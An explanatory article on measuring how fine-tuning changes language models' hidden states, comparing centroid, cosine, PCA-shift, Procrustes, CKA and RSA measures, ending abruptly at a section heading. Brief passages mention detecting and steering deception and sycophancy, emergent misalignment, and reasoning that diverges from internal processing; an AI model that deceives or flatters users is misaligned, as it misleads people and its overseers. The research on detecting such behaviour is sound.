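# Measuring how fine-tuning changes the internal representations of language models of different sizes

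## Hidden states, fine-tuning and model size

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next word is, given some text. In doing so, it produces long lists of numbers, one list per word at each stage of the computation. Developers first train the model on an enormous amount of text (pretraining), then train it further on a smaller, chosen set of material (fine-tuning). Fine-tuning can turn a raw text predictor into a chat assistant, or an assistant into a specialist in mathematics. It also changes the lists of numbers, and researchers compare the lists from before and after to measure how much changed and where. They have done this in models with about 100 million to 32 billion parameters. Much of the difficulty lies in the choices they make before computing a comparison score.

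### One sentence through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of similar layers. Given a sentence such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada," the model splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector for each. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes each token's vector as a running total. Every component of the network reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. A token's hidden state at a given layer is its vector at that layer.

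Each layer makes two additions. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes them as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$. The attention part brings in information from the hidden states at this position and earlier ones. The feed-forward part works on one position at a time. After the last layer the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by a matrix with one row per token in its vocabulary, and this gives the scores that it converts into probabilities for the next token.

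Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden state over "Chicago" cannot contain anything about "Canada", which comes later. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested which hidden states hold which information. They asked LLaMA-2-13B to label the Chicago statement as true or false, ran it again with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", and copied individual hidden states from the second run into the first. The copied states affected the model's answer in three places: over the city's name, over the end of the statement and its full stop, and at the last position, where the model produces its answer. Marks and Tegmark think the hidden states over the end of the statement represent whether the whole statement is true. A sentence therefore has no single representation; eight tokens in a 40-layer model have 320 hidden states.

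Most comparisons need one vector per prompt, so researchers pool the hidden states, either by keeping only the last token's or by averaging over all tokens. The argument for the last token is that attention can bring information from the whole prompt into its hidden state, but that state also describes the token itself. When Marks and Tegmark used the last word of each statement instead of the full stop, the main axes of variation sometimes just grouped statements by that word. Statements ending in "China", for example, formed a cluster whether they were true or false. Averaging reduces this effect but counts every token equally, including tokens with no content. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found that the markers a chat format puts around a message made up 53% of the tokens in a training example. They excluded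 these markers, which were identical in the two classes they wanted to separate and diluted the average.

### Three ways to fine-tune, and what the weights do not reveal

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example outputs. In reinforcement learning (RL) the model writes the outputs itself and a reward scores them. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set the two objectives side by side:

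$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\beta}[\log \pi(y|x)] \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} = -\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}[A(x,y)\log \pi(y|x)]$$

Here $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability the model gives output $y$ for input $x$, $\pi_\beta$ is the source of the examples, and $A$ is the reward of an output relative to other outputs for the same input. RL draws $y$ from the model, so it reweights text the model already had some chance of producing, whereas SFT can pull the model towards text it would hardly ever have written. $A$ can also be negative, and RL then makes the output less likely. In a test on science questions with a 3-billion-parameter model, Shenfeld and colleagues found that how much the model forgot depended on whether $y$ was drawn from the model, not on whether $A$ could be negative.

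Either kind of training can update every weight or use LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For a matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, LoRA trains a $d \times r$ matrix $P$ and an $r \times d$ matrix $Q$, and the model uses $W + \tfrac{\alpha}{r}PQ$, where the rank $r$ is small and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, used rank 8. With $d = 768$, that means training 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824, or about 2%, and with $d = 4{,}096$ it is 0.4%. The same rank therefore trains proportionally fewer parameters in a wider model.

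How far the weights move in fine-tuning doesn't determine how much the hidden states change. If training changes a matrix $W$ by $\Delta W$, the output for an input vector $v$ changes by $\Delta W v$. A large $\Delta W$ has no effect on the outputs if it acts only on directions that no real input uses, while a small one shifts the output for every input if it acts on a direction they all share. Later layers can then amplify or cancel the change. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives much the same reason for measuring hidden states.

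After every training step, Billa rescaled the update so that each layer's weights moved by the same fraction of their own size, one part in a thousand. In OPT-125M, a small model trained further on ordinary next-word prediction, the hidden states still changed more towards the output. The slope, which is the rise in Procrustes distance (the difference left after the best rotation) per unit of relative depth, was 0.296, against 0.208 under normal training. In Pythia-160M, which has the same number of layers and was trained on the same task, the slope went from 0.131 to zero. Some growth with depth is expected, because the hidden state is a running total that carries along changes from the layers below. The flat profile in Pythia is more surprising, and one could not have predicted it from the size of the weight updates.

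Weight statistics can also be misleading because of numerical precision. Shenfeld and colleagues examined a reported finding that RL changes only a small share of the weights. In their setting, this happened because 16-bit arithmetic rounded away many of RL's small updates. With 32-bit arithmetic, the models performed identically and the sparsity disappeared.

### What "size" means

The size of a model usually means its number of parameters, the weights that training sets. Width, the number of coordinates in a hidden state, and depth, the number of layers, largely determine it. In a standard transformer layer of width $d$, attention takes about $4d^2$ weights and the feed-forward part about $8d^2$. A stack of $L$ layers therefore holds about $12Ld^2$, and the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back come on top. The Pythia family of open research models illustrates this:

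| Model | Layers | Width | Weights in the layers ($12Ld^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 768 | 85 million |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 1,024 | 302 million |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 1.2 billion |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 6.4 billion |

From the first row to the last, the parameter count grows about 43-fold, width about fivefold and depth less than threefold. Width and depth both increase, but not in proportion to each other, as the middle rows show.

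To compare models with different numbers of layers, researchers usually plot results against relative depth (the layer's index divided by the number of layers), because layer 12 is the end of Pythia-160M but the middle of Pythia-1.4B. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) does this for four models. Differences in width are harder to handle because a vector of 1,024 coordinates can't be subtracted from one of 2,048. *Wiring Beats Blending* (2026), which compares the two middle models in the table, therefore first fits a map from the larger space to the smaller one.

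A model and its own fine-tuned version are much easier to compare. They have the same width, and their coordinates still roughly correspond because fine-tuning started from the base model's weights. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) provides good evidence of this correspondence. Laubrock joined the lower layers of a base model to the upper layers of its SFT version, and the reverse, without converting the hidden states in between. Every hybrid still produced fluent text in both model families tested.

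### The before-and-after procedure

The basic measurement runs as follows.

1. Choose a set of measurement prompts and keep it fixed.
2. Run the prompts through the original model, and at each chosen layer record one pooled hidden state per prompt. With $N$ prompts and width $D$ this gives a table of $N$ rows and $D$ columns for each layer.
3. Do the same with the fine-tuned model.
4. Compare the two tables for each layer with a distance or a similarity score.
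5. Summarise the results across layers.

Billa's version recorded hidden states at seven relative depths, from 0.10 to 1.00, for 290 short prompts on mathematics and relations, and averaged them over tokens. At each depth, Billa computed a Procrustes distance and centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how alike two representations are, then fitted a straight line through the seven values. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) had earlier applied the approach to BERT, an early 12-layer transformer, in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, with 5,000 individual tokens as rows instead of pooled prompts.

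A high score for change in a model's representations is not by itself evidence that its behaviour has changed. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that two networks can give similar outputs from quite different representations. The score also depends on several easily overlooked decisions.

A figure for how much fine-tuning changed a model means little without the prompts used to measure it. Merchant and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed BERT's representations much more on text like the training data than on Wikipedia sentences. Huan and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model with RL on mathematics alone and measured its PCA shift, the movement of average hidden states along the main axes of variation. The shift was 8.5 on mathematics prompts, 3.5 on other reasoning tasks and 36.9 on tasks that need little reasoning.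 These results may not conflict with Merchant and colleagues', who used a correlation, which has no units. PCA shift is in the raw units of the hidden states, whose scale can differ between kinds of text for reasons unrelated to training. The ranking of training tasks may depend less on the prompts. When Billa replaced the mathematical prompts with Wikipedia sentences, the slopes for BERT changed (from 0.265 to 0.207 for one training task), but the ranking of the five training tasks stayed the same.

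The final layer accounted for 41% of the total CKA-measured change in BERT, 47% in Pythia-160M, 98% in GPT-2 medium and practically all of it in OPT-125M. Recording only the middle layers of OPT-125M would therefore show almost no effect from fine-tuning.

Laubrock asked models whether a text came from a human or an AI, and compared base and post-trained versions of OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. CKA between the two versions' hidden states was 0.97 to 0.999 over the text itself, but 0.44 to 0.99 at the position where the answer forms, with medians of 0.65 to 0.85. Laubrock warns that CKA runs too high with 238 texts and about 4,000 coordinates, so the values near 1 are weak evidence that the states stayed the same, but this bias does not easily explain the difference between positions. That difference was less clear in Gemma 3, where the states over the text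 also changed noticeably.

Assistant models are trained with a chat template, which puts special tokens around each turn of a conversation. A base model may have had little or no training on these tokens. If the base model gets plain text and the assistant gets the template, the comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of the format. Laubrock therefore gave both versions the same plain prompt for the main comparisons and marked the other comparisons as confounded.

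### Linear directions

The measures so far treat all movement alike, but researchers often care about one particular kind. Linear directions are useful for measuring that kind. A hidden state with 4,096 coordinates is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. A model represents a property linearly if points with the property lie further along some direction in that space than points without it.

The simplest way to find such a direction is to subtract two averages. Marks and Tegmark averaged the hidden states of true statements ($\mu^+$) and of false ones ($\mu^-$) and took

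$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

Anything the two groups have in common cancels out. The score of a new hidden state $h$ is $\theta \cdot h$, the sum of the products of their corresponding coordinates.

The main alternative is to train a classifier and use its weights as the direction. But a classifier only has to separate the groups, so its weights may point away from the true difference to cancel noise. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares the two methods on 150 classifiers in two models, refitting each on five different portions of the data. Between the least similar refits, the median cosine (1 means the same direction) was 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in the other for classifier weights, and 0.99 in both for the difference of averages. The more stable method isn't better for every purpose. Bajwa and Poesio found that classifiers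 were better at detecting deception, while differences of averages were better at producing it when added to the hidden states. They found the reverse for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim).

The same subtraction works between two versions of one model. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) takes the mean difference in last-token hidden states between a trained and an untrained model over 12 questionnaire items. Adding this vector to the untrained model's hidden states moved its questionnaire scores by up to 13.9 points in Llama-3.1-8B and by less in two other models, so the average displacement in this study was clearly more than a by-product of training. However, one behaviour can involve several directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal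 and finds them geometrically distinct, with the safety-related ones closer to each other than to refusals over missing abilities.

### Why researchers measure this

One long-standing reason to measure these changes is to study forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model learns a new task. Evidence that hidden-state measures track forgetting is mixed. Merchant and colleagues saw large changes in BERT's top layers, but classifiers' accuracy at extracting grammatical information from the hidden states mostly fell by only 0.5 to 2%. Shenfeld and colleagues tested predictors of forgetting directly in a small image-classifying network. The distance that hidden states moved explained 52 to 55% of the variation in forgetting, while the change in the network's output probabilities on the new task explained 96%. This network is very different from a language model, but the result is a reason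 for caution about inferring forgetting directly from the distance between hidden states.

CKA can also track changes during training. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) compares the checkpoint from each epoch with the original pretrained model and treats a falling CKA as a sign of drift.

The motive most relevant to safety is to catch unwanted changes such as emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow harmful task begins to behave harmfully more broadly. Researchers can look for these changes in what a model writes, but Bajwa and Poesio argue that outputs cannot be taken at face value, since even a model's written reasoning does not always match its internal processing. Laubrock documents a harmless mismatch between hidden states and outputs. Simple classifiers could tell from every model's hidden states, almost without error, whether negated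 statements were true, but several of the base models answered questions about the same statements poorly.

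## What each measure registers and what it ignores

All the measures in this section use the two tables from the before-and-after procedure, $X$ for the original model and $Y$ for the fine-tuned one. Rows $x_i$ and $y_i$ correspond to the same prompt. The centroids, $\mu_X$ and $\mu_Y$, are the averages of each table's rows.

The measures differ mostly in what they ignore. Klabunde and colleagues classify them by invariance, where a measure is invariant to a transformation that leaves its score unchanged. The three transformations that matter most here are translation, which adds the same vector to every hidden state; rotation, which turns them all about the origin; and rescaling, which multiplies them all by the same positive number. Below, each transformation acts on $Y$ alone, as it would if fine-tuning had caused it.

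A small example with eight prompts and a width of 3 shows how the measures differ. The original hidden states are $(\pm100, \pm1, \pm1)$, one for each combination of signs, which form the corners of a long, thin box centred on the origin. The variance is 10,000 along the first axis and 1 along each of the others, so the first axis accounts for 99.98% of the total variance. Real hidden states can be similarly lopsided because a few coordinates often take unusually large values.

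Now suppose fine-tuning adds 2 to the third coordinate of every hidden state. This shift is tiny compared with the length of the box, but it equals the box's width. If the third coordinate tracked the model's inclination to refuse a request, every prompt would now score at least as high as the highest-scoring prompt did before.

### Centroid distance and cosine distance

Centroid distance is the length of the line between the two averages:

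$$d_{\text{centroid}} = \|\mu_Y - \mu_X\|$$

In the example, the centroid distance is exactly 2. Centroid distance registers a translation in any direction, even one along which the hidden states vary little. It does not register changes that leave the average in place, such as half the prompts moving one way and half moving equally far the opposite way. Rotating or rescaling $Y$ changes it, except when the centroid lies at the origin. It is in the raw units of the hidden states, so a model whose hidden states have ten times the norm gets a distance ten times larger for the same relative change.

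Cosine distance compares the direction of each prompt's hidden state before and after:

$$d_{\cos} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{x_i\cdot y_i}{\|x_i\|\,\|y_i\|}$$

Rescaling leaves the cosine distance unchanged, but translation and rotation generally change it. In the example it is 0.0002, because a perpendicular shift of 2 turns a vector of length 100 by only about one degree. The cosine can also be taken between the two centroids, but here it is undefined because the original centroid is the zero vector, which has no direction.

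Cosine distance depends on where the origin is. Adding 1,000 to the second coordinate of every hidden state in both models would leave the centroid distance at 2 but reduce the cosine distance about a hundredfold, to 0.000002. A large component shared by all hidden states can therefore make almost any change look negligible.

### PCA shift within one layer

Principal component analysis looks for the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. It starts from the covariance matrix

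$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-\mu_X)(x_i-\mu_X)^\top$$

and takes as its first component the unit vector $c_1$ that makes $c^\top C c$, the variance along $c$, as large as possible. The second component $c_2$ does the same among directions perpendicular to $c_1$. Since $c$ and $-c$ give the same variance, the sign of a component is arbitrary.

The PCA measures used on fine-tuned language models come largely from research on unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2025) takes two of these measures from Zheng and colleagues' work on forgetting and adds a summary score, the mean PCA distance. The paper's calculation has four steps.

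1. At each layer $\ell$, fit PCA to the original model's hidden states and keep the first two components, $c_{\ell,1}$ and $c_{\ell,2}$.
2. Project the hidden states of both models onto these components and average over the prompts.
3. Subtract the original averages from the updated ones. This gives a shift with two coordinates,
$$u_\ell = \big((\mu_Y-\mu_X)\cdot c_{\ell,1},\;\; (\mu_Y-\mu_X)\cdot c_{\ell,2}\big)$$
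4. Take the length of $u_\ell$ at each layer and average the lengths over all $L$ layers:
$$d_{\text{Xu}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\|u_\ell\|$$

PCA shift measures the part of the centroid's movement that lies in one plane, so it cannot exceed the centroid distance at the same layer and can be far smaller.

Xu and colleagues plot each layer as a point. The horizontal coordinate is the change along the first component, but the vertical coordinate is the average position along the second. The original model's points therefore all sit at 0 horizontally but at various heights, so only the gap between two points for the same layer is a shift.

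Xu and colleagues' formula projects the hidden states without first subtracting a mean. This doesn't affect the shift, because any vector subtracted from both models' hidden states cancels in step 3. Subtracting each model's own mean, however, would make both average projections 0, and so the shift would be 0 whatever fine-tuning had done. Xu and colleagues also give no rule for the sign of a component, but the length of $u_\ell$ doesn't depend on it.

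In the eight-point example, the first component is the first axis, and the movement along it is 0. The other two axes each have a variance of 1, so they tie for the second component. If the second axis had a variance of 1.01, it would be the second component and the shift would be 0. If the third axis had the slightly larger variance, the shift would be 2. With an exact tie, PCA may return any direction between the two axes, so the shift may be anything from 0 to 2. The two components explain 99.99% of the variance in every case, so a high share of explained variance does not guarantee that the plane contains the change.

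The example favors PCA shift because it has only three dimensions. In a model of width 4,096, a translation in a random direction would have only about 2% of its length in any given plane. Fine-tuning doesn't move hidden states in random directions, and PCA shift will be informative if the movement happens to follow the main axes of variation, but we can't tell from the score alone whether it does.

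Xu and colleagues also use PCA similarity, the cosine between the first principal component of the original model and that of the updated one. It ignores translation and rescaling but registers a rotation of the main axis. They interpret a value near −1 as a flip in direction, but the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so −1 may describe the same axis as +1, and the absolute value would be safer. PCA similarity is also unstable when the two largest variances are close. In Xu and colleagues' analysis, the loss of similarity is roughly the size of the change divided by the gap between those variances, so when the gap is small, a small change can rotate the first component a long way.

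### Combining the layers: two published versions

Huan and colleagues use the same two coordinates per layer but combine them in a different order. They average the coordinates over layers first and then measure one distance:

$$d_{\text{Huan}} = \Big\|\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}u_\ell\Big\|$$

The length of an average vector is never greater than the average length of the vectors, so $d_{\text{Huan}}\le d_{\text{Xu}}$. The two are equal only if the two-coordinate shifts at all layers point in the same direction. Otherwise the shifts at least partly cancel in $d_{\text{Huan}}$. If one layer shifts by $(3, 4)$ and another by $(-3, -4)$, $d_{\text{Xu}}$ is 5 and $d_{\text{Huan}}$ is 0.

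This cancellation would be less of a problem if the coordinates meant the same thing at every layer, but they don't. The first component at layer 5 and the first component at layer 30 are different directions, fitted separately, and each has an arbitrary sign. Suppose the shift at both layers is 3 along the first component and 4 along the second, up to sign. Depending on the signs that PCA happened to assign at the second layer, averaging gives one of four results:

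| Shift at layer 1 | Shift at layer 2 | Average of lengths (Xu) | Length of average (Huan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (3, 4) | 5 | 5 |
| (3, 4) | (−3, 4) | 5 | 4 |
| (3, 4) | (3, −4) | 5 | 3 |
| (3, 4) | (−3, −4) | 5 | 0 |

All four rows can describe the same two models and the same prompts. Some software fixes each component's sign by a rule, such as making its largest entry positive. This makes the calculation repeatable, but it doesn't make the signs comparable across layers. If the signs were effectively random, $L$ shifts of length $s$ would average out to a length of about $s/\sqrt{L}$, so a deeper model would get a lower score for the same movement per layer.

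Huan and colleagues do not specify in their definition which model's hidden states determine the components, whether they centre the data, or how they handle signs. They describe applying PCA to the hidden states of each model, which could mean a separate fit for each. Their scores are nonzero, so they cannot have fitted each model separately and centred it on its own mean, which would always give a shift of 0. They could have used separate fits without centring, but then a sign reversal could look like a shift. If the centroid projected to 50 in the first model and the second fit only reversed the sign, the apparent shift would be 100 although nothing had moved. They probably fitted the components to the original model, as in the unlearning paper, since Xiaoyu Xu carried out the PCA analysis for both papers. Even then, averaging over layers is a weakness in the scores and in any ranking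 of models based on them.

### What PCA distance showed about unlearning

Xu and colleagues wanted to know whether unlearning removes information or only makes it inaccessible. In their main experiment, they gave Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, 100 successive requests to forget text. They used gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict that text worse. Then they briefly retrained the model on the forgotten text and checked how much it recovered. The model's original accuracy on this text was 78.9%.

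| Learning rate | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after retraining | PCA distance after unlearning | PCA distance after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | about 0% | 2.1% | 133 | 105 |

Accuracy collapsed in all three runs, so it would have been hard to predict from the second column alone that two of the models would recover fully. The mean PCA distance was more than ten times larger in the run that did not recover than in the other two. This is good evidence that hidden states can contain information about a model's condition that its accuracy does not.

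The evidence that PCA distance predicts in general how well retraining restores accuracy is weaker. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent at the middle learning rate gave a distance of 2.56, and retraining brought accuracy back to 77.2%. Negative preference optimization, a gentler unlearning method, gave a distance of only 1.26 at a higher learning rate, yet retraining restored accuracy to just 43.6%. More of the change in that run may have been outside the plane of the first two components, though these results can't confirm it. PCA distance seems to rank runs of one method on one model fairly well, but to be unreliable for comparing different methods or models.

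Because this measure is in raw units, a threshold set on one model can be useless for another. At the lowest learning rate, gradient ascent moved Qwen3-14B by 25.9 and left its accuracy on the text at 75.2%. The same treatment moved Llama-3-8B-Instruct by only 1.8 but reduced its accuracy to 0.1%.

*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses centroid shifts in a two-dimensional PCA view to evaluate adding a penalty to SFT. The penalty discourages changes along the strongest directions of each weight matrix. When Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained on mathematics, the centroids stayed closer to the base model's with the penalty than with ordinary SFT. They often moved farthest with Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), a variant that weights each training token by the probability the model gives it.

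DFT moved the centroids farthest in the two-dimensional view, but its average score on six benchmarks outside mathematics fell the least, by 3.5 points, compared with 4.6 with the penalty and 6.2 with ordinary SFT. When a question counted as solved if any of four attempts succeeded, however, DFT lost 3.5 points while the other two methods gained slightly. Centroid movement is therefore consistent with forgetting under the second scoring method but not the first. The paper attributes DFT's smaller average loss to underfitting, meaning that it learned the mathematics less well, but that makes it harder to explain why its centroids moved so far.

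### Procrustes distance

The remaining measures compare how the prompts are arranged relative to one another. Procrustes distance, named after the figure in Greek myth who made guests fit his bed, first turns one table to match the other as closely as possible and then measures what is left:

$$d_{\text{Proc}} = \min_{Q}\|XQ-Y\|_F = \left(\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\|X^\top Y\|_*\right)^{1/2}$$

Here $Q$ ranges over all rotations and reflections. The norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it gives the best match without a search over $Q$. Rotating $Y$ doesn't change the distance, but rescaling it does, unless one first scales both tables to the same overall size.

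Procrustes distance, as Klabunde and colleagues define it, is affected by translation unless researchers choose to centre the tables first. For the eight points moved by 2, one per prompt, the uncentred distance is $\sqrt{8\times2^2}=\sqrt{32}\approx5.66$. After subtracting $\mu_X$ from every row of $X$ and $\mu_Y$ from every row of $Y$, it is 0. A published Procrustes distance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the researchers centred the tables. The unnormalised distance also grows with the number of prompts.

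Centred Procrustes distance and centroid distance complement each other. Writing $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$ for the centred tables, the total squared movement splits exactly into two parts:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|y_i-x_i\|^2 = N\,\|\mu_Y-\mu_X\|^2 + \|\tilde Y-\tilde X\|_F^2$$

Centroid distance measures the movement that all prompts share. Procrustes distance measures the movement that differs between prompts, after removing whatever a rotation can explain. A researcher who reports only one of them misses the movement that the other measures.

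### CKA and RSA

Centered kernel alignment never compares a hidden state in one model directly with a hidden state in the other. It builds a table for each model with one row and one column per prompt, and compares the two tables. In the linear version, each entry is the inner product of two centred hidden states:

$$K_X=\tilde X\tilde X^\top,\qquad K_Y=\tilde Y\tilde Y^\top,\qquad \text{CKA}=\frac{\text{tr}(K_XK_Y)}{\sqrt{\text{tr}(K_X^2)\;\text{tr}(K_Y^2)}}$$

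The numerator multiplies the two tables entry by entry and sums the results, so CKA is the cosine between the tables when they are treated as long vectors. Rotation doesn't affect inner products, rescaling cancels in the fraction, and centring removes translation, so none of them changes the score. For the eight points moved by 2, CKA is exactly 1.

CKA also weights directions very unequally. The sum $\text{tr}(K_X^2)$ is proportional to the sum of the squared variances, which in the example are 100,000,000, 1 and 1, so a direction with a ten-thousandth of the variance gets a hundred-millionth of the weight. Even without centring, CKA would therefore barely detect the movement of 2, because the score would still be 0.9999999.

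The name CKA covers a family of formulas. Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), in *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, examined the code of five research projects and needed 12 different names to tell their versions apart. The versions differ in three ways:

- **How they compare two prompts.** Some use the inner product, others a function that falls off with distance, so that close neighbours count more.
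- **How they estimate the numerator and denominator.** The usual estimator, equivalent to the formula above, has a bias that shrinks in proportion to the number of prompts. Two alternatives reduce or remove it.
- **What they report.** Some give the score itself, others its arccosine, which behaves as a proper distance.

Cloos and colleagues ran the versions on 100 pairs of synthetic datasets, each with 40 examples and 20 coordinates. They made the second dataset in each pair by adding noise to the first. Different versions gave very different scores for the same pair, and no simple conversion, such as rescaling, made them agree. The choice of estimator matters most when there are fewer prompts than coordinates, which is when CKA scores are too high, as Laubrock warned.

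Representational similarity analysis comes from neuroscience and uses distances in place of inner products. One lists the distance between every pair of prompts in each model and correlates the two lists:

$$\text{RSA}=\text{corr}\big(\|x_i-x_j\|,\;\|y_i-y_j\|\big)\quad\text{over all pairs } i<j$$

Eight prompts give 28 pairwise distances. Translation and rotation leave every distance unchanged, and rescaling multiplies them all by the same factor, which doesn't affect a correlation. RSA is therefore 1 for the eight points moved by 2. Klabunde and colleagues treat RSA as a framework in which the user chooses the measure of similarity between prompts and the type of correlation, and its invariances depend on both choices. The original version, for example, correlates the coordinates of two hidden states instead of measuring the distance between them, so a rotation can change its score.

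The next table summarises which transformations of $Y$ affect each measure in the versions defined here.

| Measure | Translation | Rotation | Rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid distance | changes | changes, unless the centroid is at the origin | changes, unless the centroid is at the origin |
| Cosine distance | changes | changes | unchanged |
| PCA shift | changes only for movement within the plane | usually changes, unless the centroid is at the origin | usually changes, unless the centroid is at the origin |
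| Procrustes distance, centred | unchanged | unchanged | changes |
| Linear CKA, centred | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| RSA on Euclidean distances | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

### The same eight points, rotated and reshuffled

Two more changes to the original eight points show what else the measures can miss. The first is a quarter turn in the plane of the first two axes, which sends $(a, b, c)$ to $(-b, a, c)$, so the long side of the box now lies along the second axis.

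The second change alters which prompts are neighbours by flipping the sign of the third coordinate for the four prompts whose second coordinate is +1. The other four prompts do not move. The prompts at $(100, 1, 1)$ and $(100, 1, -1)$ swap places, as do the corresponding two at the other end of the box. The set of eight points is the same as before, but four of the corners now hold different prompts.

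A neighbour-based measure compares each prompt's $k$ nearest neighbours in the two models. It is the number of neighbours that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in at least one, averaged over prompts. The results below use $k=2$ and Euclidean distance.

| Measure | All moved by 2 | Quarter turn | Neighbours reshuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid distance | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Cosine distance | 0.0002 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |
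| PCA shift | 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Procrustes distance, centred | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Linear CKA, centred | 1 | 1 | 0.99999999 |
| RSA, ordinary correlation | 1 | 1 | 0.99999 |
| RSA, rank correlation | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Overlap of two nearest neighbours | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

Cosine distance registers the quarter turn, while centroid distance and PCA shift are 0. PCA similarity would also register it, falling from 1 to 0, because the main axis of the new states is perpendicular to the old one. Centroid distance and PCA shift are 0 only because the box is centred on the origin. If the centroid had been elsewhere in the plane of the turn, it would have moved.

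Whether a measure should ignore rotation depends on the comparison. There is no reason to expect two separately trained networks to put the same information in the same coordinates, so it makes sense to treat their hidden states as equivalent if one set can be rotated onto the other. A related argument is that the next layer could undo the rotation. However, Klabunde and colleagues note that equivalence under rotation makes no sense where the axes already have fixed meanings.

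A model and its fine-tuned version are closer to this second case. Laubrock's working hybrids of base and fine-tuned layers suggest that their coordinates still roughly correspond. After the quarter turn, a classifier trained to read the first coordinate of the original model would receive −1 or +1 instead of −100 or +100, and these values would reflect a different property. CKA, RSA and Procrustes distance would all still indicate a perfect match. They would correctly reflect that the prompts are arranged in the same way, but not that directions found in the original model no longer work in the new one.

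The reshuffling is more worrying because no weighted sum of the three new coordinates correlates with the old third coordinate. If that coordinate had marked harmful requests, a linear classifier could no longer find them. Yet centroid distance and PCA shift are 0, and CKA differs from 1 by one part in a hundred million. Xu and colleagues interpret a CKA near 1 as meaning nearly identical subspaces. Here one of the three dimensions has been replaced, but CKA is still practically 1 because the other two include the long side of the box.

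Procrustes distance does better because it weights directions by their variance, not its square. Its value of 4 is still easy to overlook, since the whole table has a size of 283 and a normalised score would show a change of 1.4%. The two versions of RSA differ for a similar reason. An ordinary correlation depends almost entirely on the contrast between distances of about 2 within each end of the box and about 200 between the ends. A rank correlation uses only the order of the distances, so small differences count as well. Neighbour overlap ignores the far end and shows the largest change, but it is sensitive to noise because when many prompts are almost equally close, tiny movements can change which ones count as nearest.

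### PCA on the differences

PCA shift applies PCA to the original model's hidden states to find the directions along which the prompts differed before fine-tuning, then measures movement along those directions. Applying PCA to the differences $y_i-x_i$ instead finds the directions along which the change varies from prompt to prompt, even if the original hidden states hardly varied along them.

In the reshuffled example, four prompts have a difference of $+2$ or $-2$ in the third coordinate and the other four have none. PCA on the differences returns the third axis, which accounts for all the variance. PCA shift gave 0 for the same change.

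Centring also matters for PCA on the differences. When all eight points move by 2 along the third axis, every difference is $(0, 0, 2)$. Ordinary PCA first subtracts the average difference, which leaves only zeros. Without that subtraction, the leading direction is the third axis, and it accounts for the whole change. The average difference gives the same direction more simply, so it is sensible to record the average and then run PCA on what remains.

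PCA on differences also requires coordinates that correspond between the two models, which limits it to comparing a model with its own descendants. Even then, a rotation complicates the result. After the quarter turn, the leading direction of the differences runs diagonally from the old main axis to the new one, so it matches neither.

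## Why scores from models of different sizes are hard to compare

The measures so far compare a model with its own fine-tuned version. To learn whether fine-tuning changes large models more than small ones, researchers also have to compare the scores across sizes. CKA tends to rise with width, so a larger model can seem to have changed less than a smaller one when both changed equally. With 290 measurement prompts, for example, the same amount of change could give a CKA between original and fine-tuned hidden states of 0.86 in a model of width 768 and 0.97 in one of width 4,096. Depth, units and the training recipe cause further problems.

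### How width inflates similarity

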